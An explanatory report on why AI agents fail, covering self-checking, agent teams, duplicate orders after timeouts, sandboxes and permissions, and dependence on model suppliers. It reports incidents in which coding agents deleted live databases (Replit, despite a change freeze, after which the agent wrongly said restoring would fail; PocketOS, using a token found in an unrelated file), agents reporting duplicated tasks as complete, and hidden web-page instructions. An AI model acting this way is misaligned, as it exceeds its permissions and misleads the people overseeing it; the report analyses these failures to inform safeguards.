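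Adding votes among checkers can make checking better or worse. Iyengar compared a single call to a judge picked at random from eight with the majority vote of nine such calls. On competition mathematics, the majority accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single judge, because a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge, and the system's success rose by up to 4.8 points. A company can find out whether voting would help with its own work by having people label a small sample first.

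### Checking its own work

The easiest checker to add is the same model with a new prompt, but it is also the most likely to make the same errors as the agent. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

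Models have some ability to detect their own mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model was strongly biased towards approving its own answers, but it usually replaced wrong answers that researchers presented as somebody else's. It replaced 75% of the plausible ones and 99% of those unrelated to the question. Most of the replacements were right, probably because the model could already answer the question correctly. Correcting a mistake is much harder when the model would have made the same mistake itself.

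Prompts that make a model more suspicious also have a drawback. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that self-checking looked reasonably accurate overall, but that models increasingly failed to recognize correct answers over successive rounds of correction. Larger models were not consistently better. The paper describes an alternative in which the model writes questions about the facts and calculations in its answer, answers them without seeing the original, and then compares the new answers with it.

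Training can improve self-checking considerably. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models became much better at judging their own solutions and those of other models. A company that rents its model usually has to wait for the supplier to do this training.

The maker of an agent product can control what the checker reads and what it looks for. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the records of a simulated customer-support desk. Some faults left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the request and the reply could not detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

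Real runs are messier than scripted support-desk runs with one planted fault each. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find the first error in agents' runs. Their accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of runs. The models overlooked bad reasoning and tool misuse, and sometimes marked correct steps as wrong based on rules they had invented.

Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey of long-running agents that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside information. For the baker's spreadsheet, rereading the saved notes would only confirm the wrong price. Reopening the maker's page to compare the figure and its unit would give the checker evidence missing from the notes. The scaffold must then act on the result, because agents in failed runs often ignored such evidence.

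### Teams of agents

Many products, including Manus, divide a task among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines when this helps by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team, across nine models and six benchmarks, with the same limit on total turns. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. The other three had a coordinator, discussion among equals, or both.

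| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to split between agents, because one can read company filings while another looks at news about regulation. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which used up turns and left less room for the actual work. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on these tasks. Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, using a team lowered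 success by 0.3%.

Kim and colleagues suggest that teams of agents stop outperforming a single agent once the single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is a loose guide at best. The best team still did slightly better on office tasks, where a single agent scored 63%, and teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where it scored 34%. Both software benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences on them are weak evidence.

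The paper also reports that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. Those figures are estimates of wasted work based on the text in the run records. The teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The separate design also does not test voting, because the program that joined the agents' results never compared them.

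Teams often look better in other studies because they use more computing power. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave one agent and five team designs the same number of tokens for reasoning, on questions that require combining several facts. Across three model families, the single agent did as well as the teams or better, except when the researchers made it harder for that agent to use what was in its context window. Separate agents with short records are therefore most likely to help on jobs that would put more in one record than the model can use well, such as reading the websites of a hundred box makers instead of five.

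## Browsing, sandboxes and actions that cannot be undone

Checking and voting work by discarding bad attempts, which is safe while an attempt is only text, such as a reading of a price. But if the baker's agent orders 500 cake boxes, discarding that attempt doesn't cancel the order. Tools let an agent do more than write text, and each tool can fail in its own ways.

### What browsing and running code add

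Neither the company that builds an agent nor the one that supplies its model controls the web pages the agent opens. A price can change between two visits, so two faultless runs can give different answers. Some sites block automated visitors, and an agent may mistake the block notice for the page it requested. Other pages would mislead even a careful person, for example by advertising a low price that applies only to orders of 10,000 boxes.

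A page can also contain hidden instructions, and the model has no certain way to tell them from the user's, because it reads both as parts of one long text. Ordinary error rates are a poor guide to this risk, because whoever writes the page chooses when to attack. Voting doesn't help much, since every vote comes from a model that has read the same page.

Running code gives much more exact feedback than browsing. A program that divides by zero stops with an error, while misreading a price produces no signal. But correct code can still fail because of missing software, a full disk or a dropped connection. The feedback also covers only the command, so the model still has to work out what it means for the task. The coding agent that received "sudo: not found", for example, mistook an accurate message for a lack of permission.

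### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox limits what the agent can damage, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to get the prices right. It may even make success less likely if the sandboxed machine lacks a program the task needs or blocks a site the agent has to visit.

A sandbox cannot protect an outside account once the agent holds its password or access token. The command still starts inside the sandbox, but the deletion, payment or email happens on someone else's computer, which processes the request like any other from that account. An agent with the baker's email password can therefore still send harmful emails to the baker's customers, even though the sandbox protects the baker's laptop.

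### When the first attempt may have worked

If the agent sends the order for boxes and the connection drops before a reply arrives, the agent sees the same error whether or not the maker received the order. It could order twice if it tries again, or end up with no boxes if it gives up.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on this problem in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment. The simulation keeps a record of every action that took effect, so a duplicate counts even if the agent later refunds it. Each task told the agent to do everything exactly once. These are the results for the six strongest models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

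| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an error | A server error | 8% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

When only the reply got lost, the agents usually checked whether the action had happened, found that it had, and moved on. When the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, so many agents sent it again. In the last case, the agents received no error. Eight of the nine models scored 74% or 75% in that case, which is probably just the share of actions in the test that the services could not protect against repeats.

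Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of slow requests. An agent that sees a timeout and then an empty order list can't tell whether the request was lost or is just slow. To be sure of finishing the task when a request is lost, the agent must resend it at some point, which creates a duplicate if the original was only slow and arrives later. Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's test with delays of up to two hours, a scaffold that waited an hour before checking avoided duplicates and finished the task in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

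A better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service acts on each label once and answers any repeat with the original result. In the standard version of the test, only billing and one social network accepted keys. When Li made every service accept them, without changing the model or the scaffold, agents attached them in 98% of runs and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. But only the outside service can add support for keys, so if the box maker's website doesn't accept them, neither Manus nor Anthropic can change that.

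The scaffold can make matters worse by resending failed requests before the model sees the error, as a lot of ordinary network software does. In Li's tests, this cut the share of runs that performed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *UndoBench*. They ran each task once normally and once with a fault, to separate an agent's ability to do a task from its ability to recover. The two small Llama models in their main experiment succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. When the reply to a request got lost, the models completed only 46.7% of the tasks they could do normally. With automatic retries, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate.

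Newer models did no better. With automatic retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21% of the runs it could otherwise complete, and 66% of all its runs with a lost reply produced a duplicate. In Li's experiment, the same model duplicated only 14% of the time on faults that a check could resolve. The gap is probably because Sah and colleagues' scaffold automatically retried failed calls up to three times, while Li's left that decision to the model. The *UndoBench* averages also depend on the choice of its 12 test tasks. In the main experiment, automatic retries always produced a duplicate on five of the tasks and never did on some others.

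For Gemini and a second commercial model, GLM-5.2, automatic retries recovered 78% of runs when the fault came before the action had started, but only 21% when it came after the action had taken effect. When every service supported keys, recovery in the latter case rose to 97% and there were no duplicates.

On four tasks, Sah and colleagues could test what happens when a fault strikes halfway through an action. In one, a leftover lock file stopped the next Git command. Neither retries nor keys recovered any of these runs. A key prevents a service from repeating an action, but it doesn't repair a half-finished one. Checking before retrying recovered 26% of the runs, all from one task.

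### Rewording the same request

Software usually detects duplicates by comparing a new request with earlier ones, which works for ordinary programs because they resend exactly the same data. A language model writes the request again when it retries, and may word it differently. A simple comparison would treat "Please send 500 boxes" and "We would like to order 500 boxes" as two orders, though a person would recognize them as the same one.

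Keys can have the same weakness. *UndoBench* calculates its keys from the tool's name and the values in the call, so a reworded email would get a new key. Sah and colleagues didn't test rewording, but Li's data suggest that retries rarely get a new key when the model manages the key itself. After a slow request, agents reused the original key in 432 retries, and none produced a duplicate. In two other retries the agent made up a new key, once by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt with no key, and 68% of them produced duplicates.

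The scaffold can avoid the problem by assigning one key to each intended action, such as "the order for the bakery", and attaching that key however the model words the request. With keys based on content, the service will also ignore the second of two identical orders, even if the baker wants both.

Users may not learn about a duplicate from the agent, which reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with one. Li also found no sign that agents take more care with irreversible actions. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an email or comment without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions, though the difference may be due to chance.

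### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted a live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's own account, had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

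The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database wouldn't work. Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back.

The model ignored its instructions, but the failure was in the permissions, which gave the agent direct access to the live database while it worked on the app. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model, with no technical restriction to enforce it. A separate test database would have prevented the loss, because the agent would have had only test data to delete. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that separation within days, along with better ways to restore data and work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on a development database and, for most apps, can read live data only through a copy it can't change.

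### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on servers run by a third company, Railway.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, the copy of the system used for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a one-line deletion request. The volume held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that PocketOS could see.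 The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made through Railway's website, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway staff knew of this gap. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, about data that another customer lost around 13 April, an employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the website.

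Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been narrower. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, but concedes that the setup page didn't make the choice clear. Both may be partly right, because those tokens limit where the holder can act, while Crane wanted to limit which actions the holder could take. A token restricted to staging would have saved the database, but one for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the live site's data.

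The deletion followed a series of failures. The model treated the volume as belonging only to staging without confirming it, and the written rules in Cursor and in the project didn't prevent the mistake. As Crane puts it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." The permissions allowed far more than the small job required, and Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion without the delay that Railway already offered on its website. That delay would have let PocketOS undo the deletion, since Crane noticed it within minutes. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the delay now covers its programming interface too.

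Afterwards, the Replit agent wrote that it had panicked, and Claude listed the rules it had broken. These accounts are weak evidence of what caused the actions, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct.

Both companies got their data back, but others may not. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* reported the loss of "hundreds of days" of production work.

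### One loss every two days

A company whose agent does 1,000 tasks a day and fails at 1% of them has ten failures a day. If 5% of those failures do damage that nobody can undo, the company has one irreversible failure every two days. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% would reduce that to one every 20 days. Making nine out of ten of the irreversible failures reversible would have the same effect and is often much easier.

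To compare the ways of doing this, suppose that 50 of the 1,000 tasks include a risky action, that all the losses come from those 50, and that half the losses are deleted data and the other half are messages or payments. The effects below are invented, but the arithmetic shows where people's time goes:

| Control | Assumed effect | One loss every | Human time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 days | None |
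| Approval of every task | Catches 50%; 30 seconds per task | 4 days | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Approval of the 50 risky actions | Catches 80%; one minute each | 10 days | 50 minutes |
| Narrow permissions | Prevent 60%, but also block 10 legitimate tasks; 5 minutes each | 5 days | 50 minutes |
| Backups | Restore 90% of deleted data; one hour each | 3.6 days | 14 minutes |
| Staged changes | Catch 60%; one 20-minute review of the day's changes | 5 days | 20 minutes |

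Approving every request takes more than a full working day and may catch fewer harmful actions than approving only the 50 risky ones. Only one request in 2,000 would be harmful, compared with one in 100 among the risky actions, and a person who has clicked "yes" a thousand times is unlikely to read the next request carefully.

A reviewer also needs to know what the action will do. The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and the agent treated its contents as test data. If Cursor had shown Crane that request with the agent's explanation, Crane might well have approved it. A warning from Railway that the volume held a live database would have been far more useful.

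Agents can save their operators' attention by asking for help only when they are unsure. In Li's tests, runs with a fault used an average of 0.6 minutes of a simulated operator's time. But agents often don't ask when they should. When strong models had no way to check whether an action had happened, they asked the operator 87% of the time and produced duplicates in 13% of runs. When they could check, they relied on the result even if it was out of date, and produced duplicates in about 30% of runs.

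A safety feature can also discourage a model from asking the operator. Li gave GPT-6 Sol a scaffold described as checking before any request was repeated. After slow requests, the share of runs in which the model asked the operator fell from 12% to 3%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the scaffold, like the model, couldn't detect requests still in transit.

Narrow permissions take the most work at the start, when someone has to determine what each task needs. After that, they need attention only when they block a legitimate action. They also work when the model doesn't follow its instructions, because the outside service rejects any request the permissions don't allow.

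Backups need almost no attention until something goes wrong, but they must be inaccessible with any credentials the agent can use. Backups also can't recall an email or cancel a payment. When OpenAI's Operator made an unauthorized purchase, a confirmation step before payment or a card with a low limit would have helped.

Staged changes wait in a list until someone approves them, or can be undone for a while after they take effect. Reviewing a day's changes together is quicker than answering 50 interruptions, but some work can't wait a day. An undo period takes even less attention, but somebody has to notice the mistake before the period ends. It's easy to notice that a whole database has disappeared, and much harder to notice one wrong record in a run that the agent reported as complete.

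The controls also work well together. With the figures above, narrowing permissions and then requiring approval for the remaining risky actions would reduce losses to one every 25 days, and adding backups would extend that to about 45 days. This assumes that each control misses different mistakes, which is as optimistic as it is for two checkers.

Counting losses also gives a double order of cake boxes the same weight as a deleted company database, much like the averages that the Princeton group avoided when it scored safety. Narrow permissions limit the size of a loss as well as the number of losses, an advantage that the table leaves out. For example, an agent that can spend at most $200 can still order the wrong boxes, but it can't empty the bakery's account.

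## What depending on a supplier adds

A $200 spending limit works whatever the model does, because the bank enforces it. The company that sells the agent has no such control over the model. The supplier can run it badly, filter its answers, retire it or switch it off. Any of these can make the agent fail, even if nobody has changed the scaffold.

### Services in a chain

An agent may need its model, browser and sandbox all at the same time, and its maker may rent each from a different company. Suppose the model service works 99.5% of the time, the browser service 99.5% and the sandbox 99.9%. If they fail independently, all three work about 98.9% of the time (0.995 × 0.995 × 0.999). The agent is then out of service for about 96 hours a year, compared with 44 hours for the model alone. If the services tend to fail together, perhaps because they share a data center, the agent's total downtime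 would be slightly lower.

A long run has less than a 98.9% chance of avoiding an outage, because one can begin during the run. If outages start at random and last an hour on average, about 4% of three-hour runs will encounter one.

Many outages are partial. On 16 July 2026, a fault at a supplier caused errors for four and a half hours with Claude Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers several companies' models. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an average error rate of 1.4% and a peak of 30.85%. Another fault at the supplier affected the same model for about an hour on 30 July (GitHub, 2026).

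At an error rate of 1.4%, a run with 50 model calls would have only a 49% chance of avoiding an error. The scaffold can safely repeat a model call, though not an order for cake boxes. One retry per call would raise that chance to 99% if the errors were independent. At the peak rate, fewer than 1% of such runs would have finished even with one retry per call, so a scaffold would do better to save its record and wait.

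Suppliers also limit how much a customer can use in a given period, and customers can reach the limit without doing more work than usual. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that their allowances were running out unusually fast. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the record. The shortened record no longer matched the cached copy, so the cache stopped reducing users' consumption.

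### Worse answers from the same model

In August and early September 2025, Claude gave some customers worse answers, although its name and weights were the same as before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blames three bugs in the software that runs the model:

- The first sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.
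- The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- The third sometimes removed the likeliest next token from the candidates. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

With the first bug, once a request reached the wrong server, the user's later requests usually went there too. If the errors had been random, a rate of 0.8% would have affected a third of all 50-call runs. Because they were concentrated on the same users, the bug affected fewer runs but did more damage to each. Voting might not have helped an affected agent, because all the votes could have come from the same server.

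The effect also depended on where a company rented the model. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers on Amazon's cloud, and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The other two bugs affected neither cloud. Two products with the same scaffold and model could have differed in reliability just because their makers rented the model from different sellers.

Anthropic introduced the first bug on 5 August and fixed the routing on 4 September. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. A company that rents the model has even less information, since it sees only the answers it receives and can't inspect the servers.

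Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers can't check that, but the account of the three bugs is specific enough to be believable.

### Retired versions

A supplier or reseller can also stop offering the model version a company tested its product on. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that Copilot would drop six models on 1 September, including Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6 had come out only in February. Individual subscribers on annual plans kept one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a longer contract can delay some removals.

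The notice can be much shorter. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) appeared on 18 June and took effect on 29 June. Eleven days is very little time to repeat a test that needs 299 successes to support a claim of 99% reliability, fix whatever the new model breaks, and test again.

GitHub made these decisions about its own product, and a model it removes from Copilot may still be available from the model's maker. That helps a company that can buy access directly from the maker, but not one that built its workflow inside Copilot.

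### Filters between the agent and its model

Suppliers put *content filters*, usually smaller models, between the customer and the main model to block dangerous requests and answers. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said its less capable Opus 4.8 would answer some queries instead. It said the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests but intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

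That average covers all kinds of work, so it is a poor guide for a specialist product. A writer on the law firm Steptoe's blog reports that Fable 5 refused to answer innocuous patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products. A company selling an agent to patent lawyers could therefore have a much higher rate of blocked requests than the average.

A supplier can also change a model's filter without changing the model's name. After a stricter filter arrived in July, the BridgeMind project repeated its coding benchmark, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. According to the blog Rentier Digital, only three of the 12 debugging tasks reached Fable 5. The other nine went to Opus 4.8, and the benchmark scored them as zero. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a personal blog and covers only 12 tasks. The account of the scoring must also be incomplete, since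 nine zeros out of 12 would limit a simple average to 25. The score may also understate what a customer would have received, because Opus 4.8's answers may have been good. But the drop is consistent with Anthropic's warning that the new filter would flag more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging.

In older systems, a blocked request could end the whole run. Wang and colleagues found this in a public collection of failed runs, which includes 58 hand-built runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an *orchestrator* that plans the work and tracks its progress. In 26 of the 58 (45%), the supplier's filter rejected a call the orchestrator made to review progress, and the orchestrator crashed. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written.

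The count comes from searching the raw records for the error message, so it doesn't depend on the labels Claude assigned in the rest of the study. The search found no such crash in the collection's 126 other runs, which came from a different system. Since the collection contains only failed runs, it can't show how often filters stop agents in general.

The supplier's filter caused the crash, but the scaffold's design caused the false answer. Its programmers could have made it report that the supplier had blocked a request. Current scaffolds can have a similar weakness. A scaffold that ends a run whenever the model replies without a tool call, as Manus's does, could treat a refusal as a finished answer unless it checks for refusals separately. Fable 5 marks its refusals with a special code, and the unofficial digest Claude Marketplaces warned developers that software calling the model directly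 has to handle that code itself.

### June 2026: a model disappears overnight

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

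The dispute was about a method that researchers at Amazon had found for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the stricter filter, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes.

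Products built on the model lost it at once. GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot on 9 June and suspended it everywhere in Copilot three days later. GitLab, a competing service for software developers, still listed Fable 5 in its agent's menu after the model had stopped working. Users who chose it got an error, and error rates stayed high until engineers removed it, according to GitLab's *2026-06-13* (2026). Even then, users had to pick another model by hand.

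This was a real but easy version of the cut-off test. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have built anything that worked only with it, and both products already offered other models. Suddenly losing a model that thousands of products had used for a year would do far more damage.

Product makers have little basis for estimating how likely that is. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the US government's new arrangement a de facto licensing system for AI models. The government had not published the framework behind it by October, so it was unclear even which models the arrangement covers.

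### Thirty products and three families of models

GitHub and GitLab are competitors, but they lost the same model within hours of each other. Many other products also share suppliers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documented 30 widely used agent products as of 31 December 2025. Apart from the Chinese products, nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Nine let users choose between suppliers.

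A shared model makes agents fail at the same time. Suppose the bakery keeps a second agent product as a backup. If the two products use different models that are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both models will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If the products use the same model, that rises to about 44 hours. Products that share a model are also likely to give some of the same wrong answers, so comparing their results will reveal fewer mistakes.

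Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that a price change, outage or safety regression in one model "could cascade across hundreds of AI agents." Sharing a few models also has an advantage, because outside evaluators can focus on those models, and when a supplier fixes a fault, every product built on that model benefits.

There is little published evidence about the products themselves. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products and no outside testing for 23. Only four had safety documents about the agent rather than the model inside it. For Manus, they found information in one of eight safety categories, which tied it for last place. They used only public sources, so some companies may have run tests without publishing them, but a buyer can't rely on tests that nobody outside the company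 has seen.

### Who was responsible for the wrong price?

If a product gives the baker a wrong price, several firms may have contributed. The model may have misread the page, or the scaffold may have cut the line that gave the unit. The supplier may have sent the request to a faulty server, or its filter may have passed it to a weaker model. The baker has neither the product company's record of the run nor the supplier's server logs.

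Even a full record of the run may not show which part of the system caused the failure. In the 25 Magentic-One runs that ended with an answer no agent had written, human judges blamed the orchestrator in four and another agent in 21, usually the web-browsing agent. Some of those judgements may be fair, since an earlier mistake could already have ruined the run. But the labels don't record that the filter had stopped the orchestrator or that the scaffold had supplied the answer. Anyone using them to decide what to repair would have started with the web browsing.

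Some products add another party. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets its customers use templates to build agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use of these agents, and its customers can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single company in such a chain is clearly responsible. They also warn that testing only the model can falsely reassure buyers, because much of an agent's behavior depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

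Better records would solve part of the problem. A scaffold can log which model answered each call, whether a filter intervened and which errors came back, so the product company could at least rule out its own software before asking the supplier to check the servers.

### Fixed versions and regression tests

Many suppliers let customers request a fixed version of a model instead of the newest one. This keeps upgrades from changing the agent until the supplier retires that version. A fixed version would not have prevented the problems of August 2025, which came from bugs in the servers. A stricter filter can also change a fixed version's answers. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* calls any score measured with Fable 5's filters on a moving target, because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time.

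*Regression tests*, which repeat the same tasks to check whether results have got worse, can in principle detect all these changes, but they need many runs. If an agent normally succeeds 90% of the time, a company needs about 200 runs before a change and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate to 80%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a fall to 87%, it needs about 1,800 runs before and 1,800 after.

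Small drops in performance do happen, and suppliers miss them too. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, after weeks of internal testing had found no problems. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in scores on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

Checking for specific faults takes less work than measuring average scores. A few lines of code can detect Thai characters in an English answer, and one occurrence is enough to trigger an alert. Anthropic added such a check after the 2025 bugs. A product company could do the same for refusals, malformed tool calls and answers from a different model than the one it requested, though these checks would miss a well-formed answer that is wrong.

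### Switching to another supplier

A second supplier is the most obvious protection against an outage. If the scaffold can switch between two models that are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, at least one is available 99.9975% of the time. The availability of the whole chain then rises from 98.9% to 99.4%, and most of the remaining downtime comes from the browser service. During the outage on 16 July, Copilot users could avoid the errors by choosing another model or the "Auto" setting.

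Switching worked there because Copilot already supported the alternatives. If a company has tuned its scaffold to one model, a replacement may perform badly in it. Even Anthropic has to retune Claude Code for each new Claude model, and it began retuning for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before releasing the model. As part of that work, it added the 25-word limit because Opus 4.7 was wordier than the previous model.

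Some breakage comes from changes in how models split text into tokens. Claude Marketplaces reported that recent Claude models, including Fable 5, split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones. A record that used to take 160,000 tokens would take 208,000, which is past the point where Ji found that most models get worse. A scaffold that shortened the record at a fixed number of tokens would have to shorten it sooner and lose more of the text. The same usage limit would also cover about a quarter less work.

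If an agent switches suppliers in the middle of a run, the new supplier has no cached copy of the record, so the first call is charged at full price for the entire history. At July 2025 Claude Sonnet prices, a record of 100,000 tokens would cost 30 cents instead of three. The new model also inherits any false statements the old one wrote into the record.

Data retention terms can also differ between models. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days so that its filters can check them for misuse, but it keeps nothing from its other models in Copilot. GitHub therefore left Fable 5 off by default for business customers. A scaffold that switched to Fable 5 automatically could break the product company's promises to its own customers about data retention.

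The company therefore has to test a backup model in its own scaffold, preferably by continuously sending it a small share of real work. The same event can also restrict two suppliers at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that while the government was blocking Fable 5, it also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Older models from both companies remained available, so a product that could run on a slightly weaker model would have kept working.

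### Keeping a copy of the weights

A company that downloads an open-weight model can keep the same version for as long as it likes. No supplier can retire that copy, put a filter in front of it or change the servers without warning.

The open model may be less capable than the best rented one, but how much that matters depends on the work. In tests by Dan and colleagues, the open-weight Kimi K3 solved at least 96% of the main set of bug-fixing tasks in every scaffold, so an agent that fixes similar bugs might lose little by using it. Those scores are weaker evidence for harder or longer jobs, so a company would have to test the model on its own work.

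A company that uses an open model still needs someone to run it. If it rents servers from a hosting firm, it still depends on a supplier, though it can move the same weights to another host. If it runs its own servers, it can still have outages and serving bugs, and it will probably have fewer engineers to find them. Cost is another obstacle, and was the main reason Manus gave up open models.

For many products, a sensible compromise is to rent a leading model for daily work and keep a tested open model as a backup. The backup may do worse on hard tasks, but it will still be available if the supplier withdraws the main model at short notice.

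### What a laboratory's own agent shares

An AI lab that sells an agent built on its own model avoids some of these risks. Anthropic decides when to retire a Claude version, so a retirement can't surprise the Claude Code team the way it can surprise GitHub's customers. Anthropic can also compare the agent's records with its own server logs.

Outages, serving bugs, filters and government orders also affect the laboratory's own agent. Claude Code users had requests misrouted in August 2025 and lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic also can't switch to a rival's model during an outage without defeating the purpose of selling its own.

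| Risk | Product on a rented model | Laboratory's own agent | Product on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Can switch suppliers if it has prepared | No outside supplier to switch to | Depends on its own servers or its host |
| Serving bug | Can only detect it and complain | Can fix it once engineers find it | Can fix it on its own servers |
| Retired version | The supplier sets the date | The laboratory sets the date | The copy keeps working |
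| Content filter | The supplier tunes it | The laboratory tunes it, but its agent still meets it | Only filters the company adds |
| Government order | Can lose the model at once | Can lose the model at once | The copy still runs, though using it could become illegal |

A laboratory that owns both the model and the scaffold can still be slow to find a fault. In March and April 2026, three changes to Anthropic's scaffold made Claude Code worse while the model service worked normally. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another introduced the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and the third added the 25-word limit. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm its cause. The three changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that other companies use to build agents with Anthropic's scaffold.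 Companies that had written their own scaffolds and called the model directly weren't affected.
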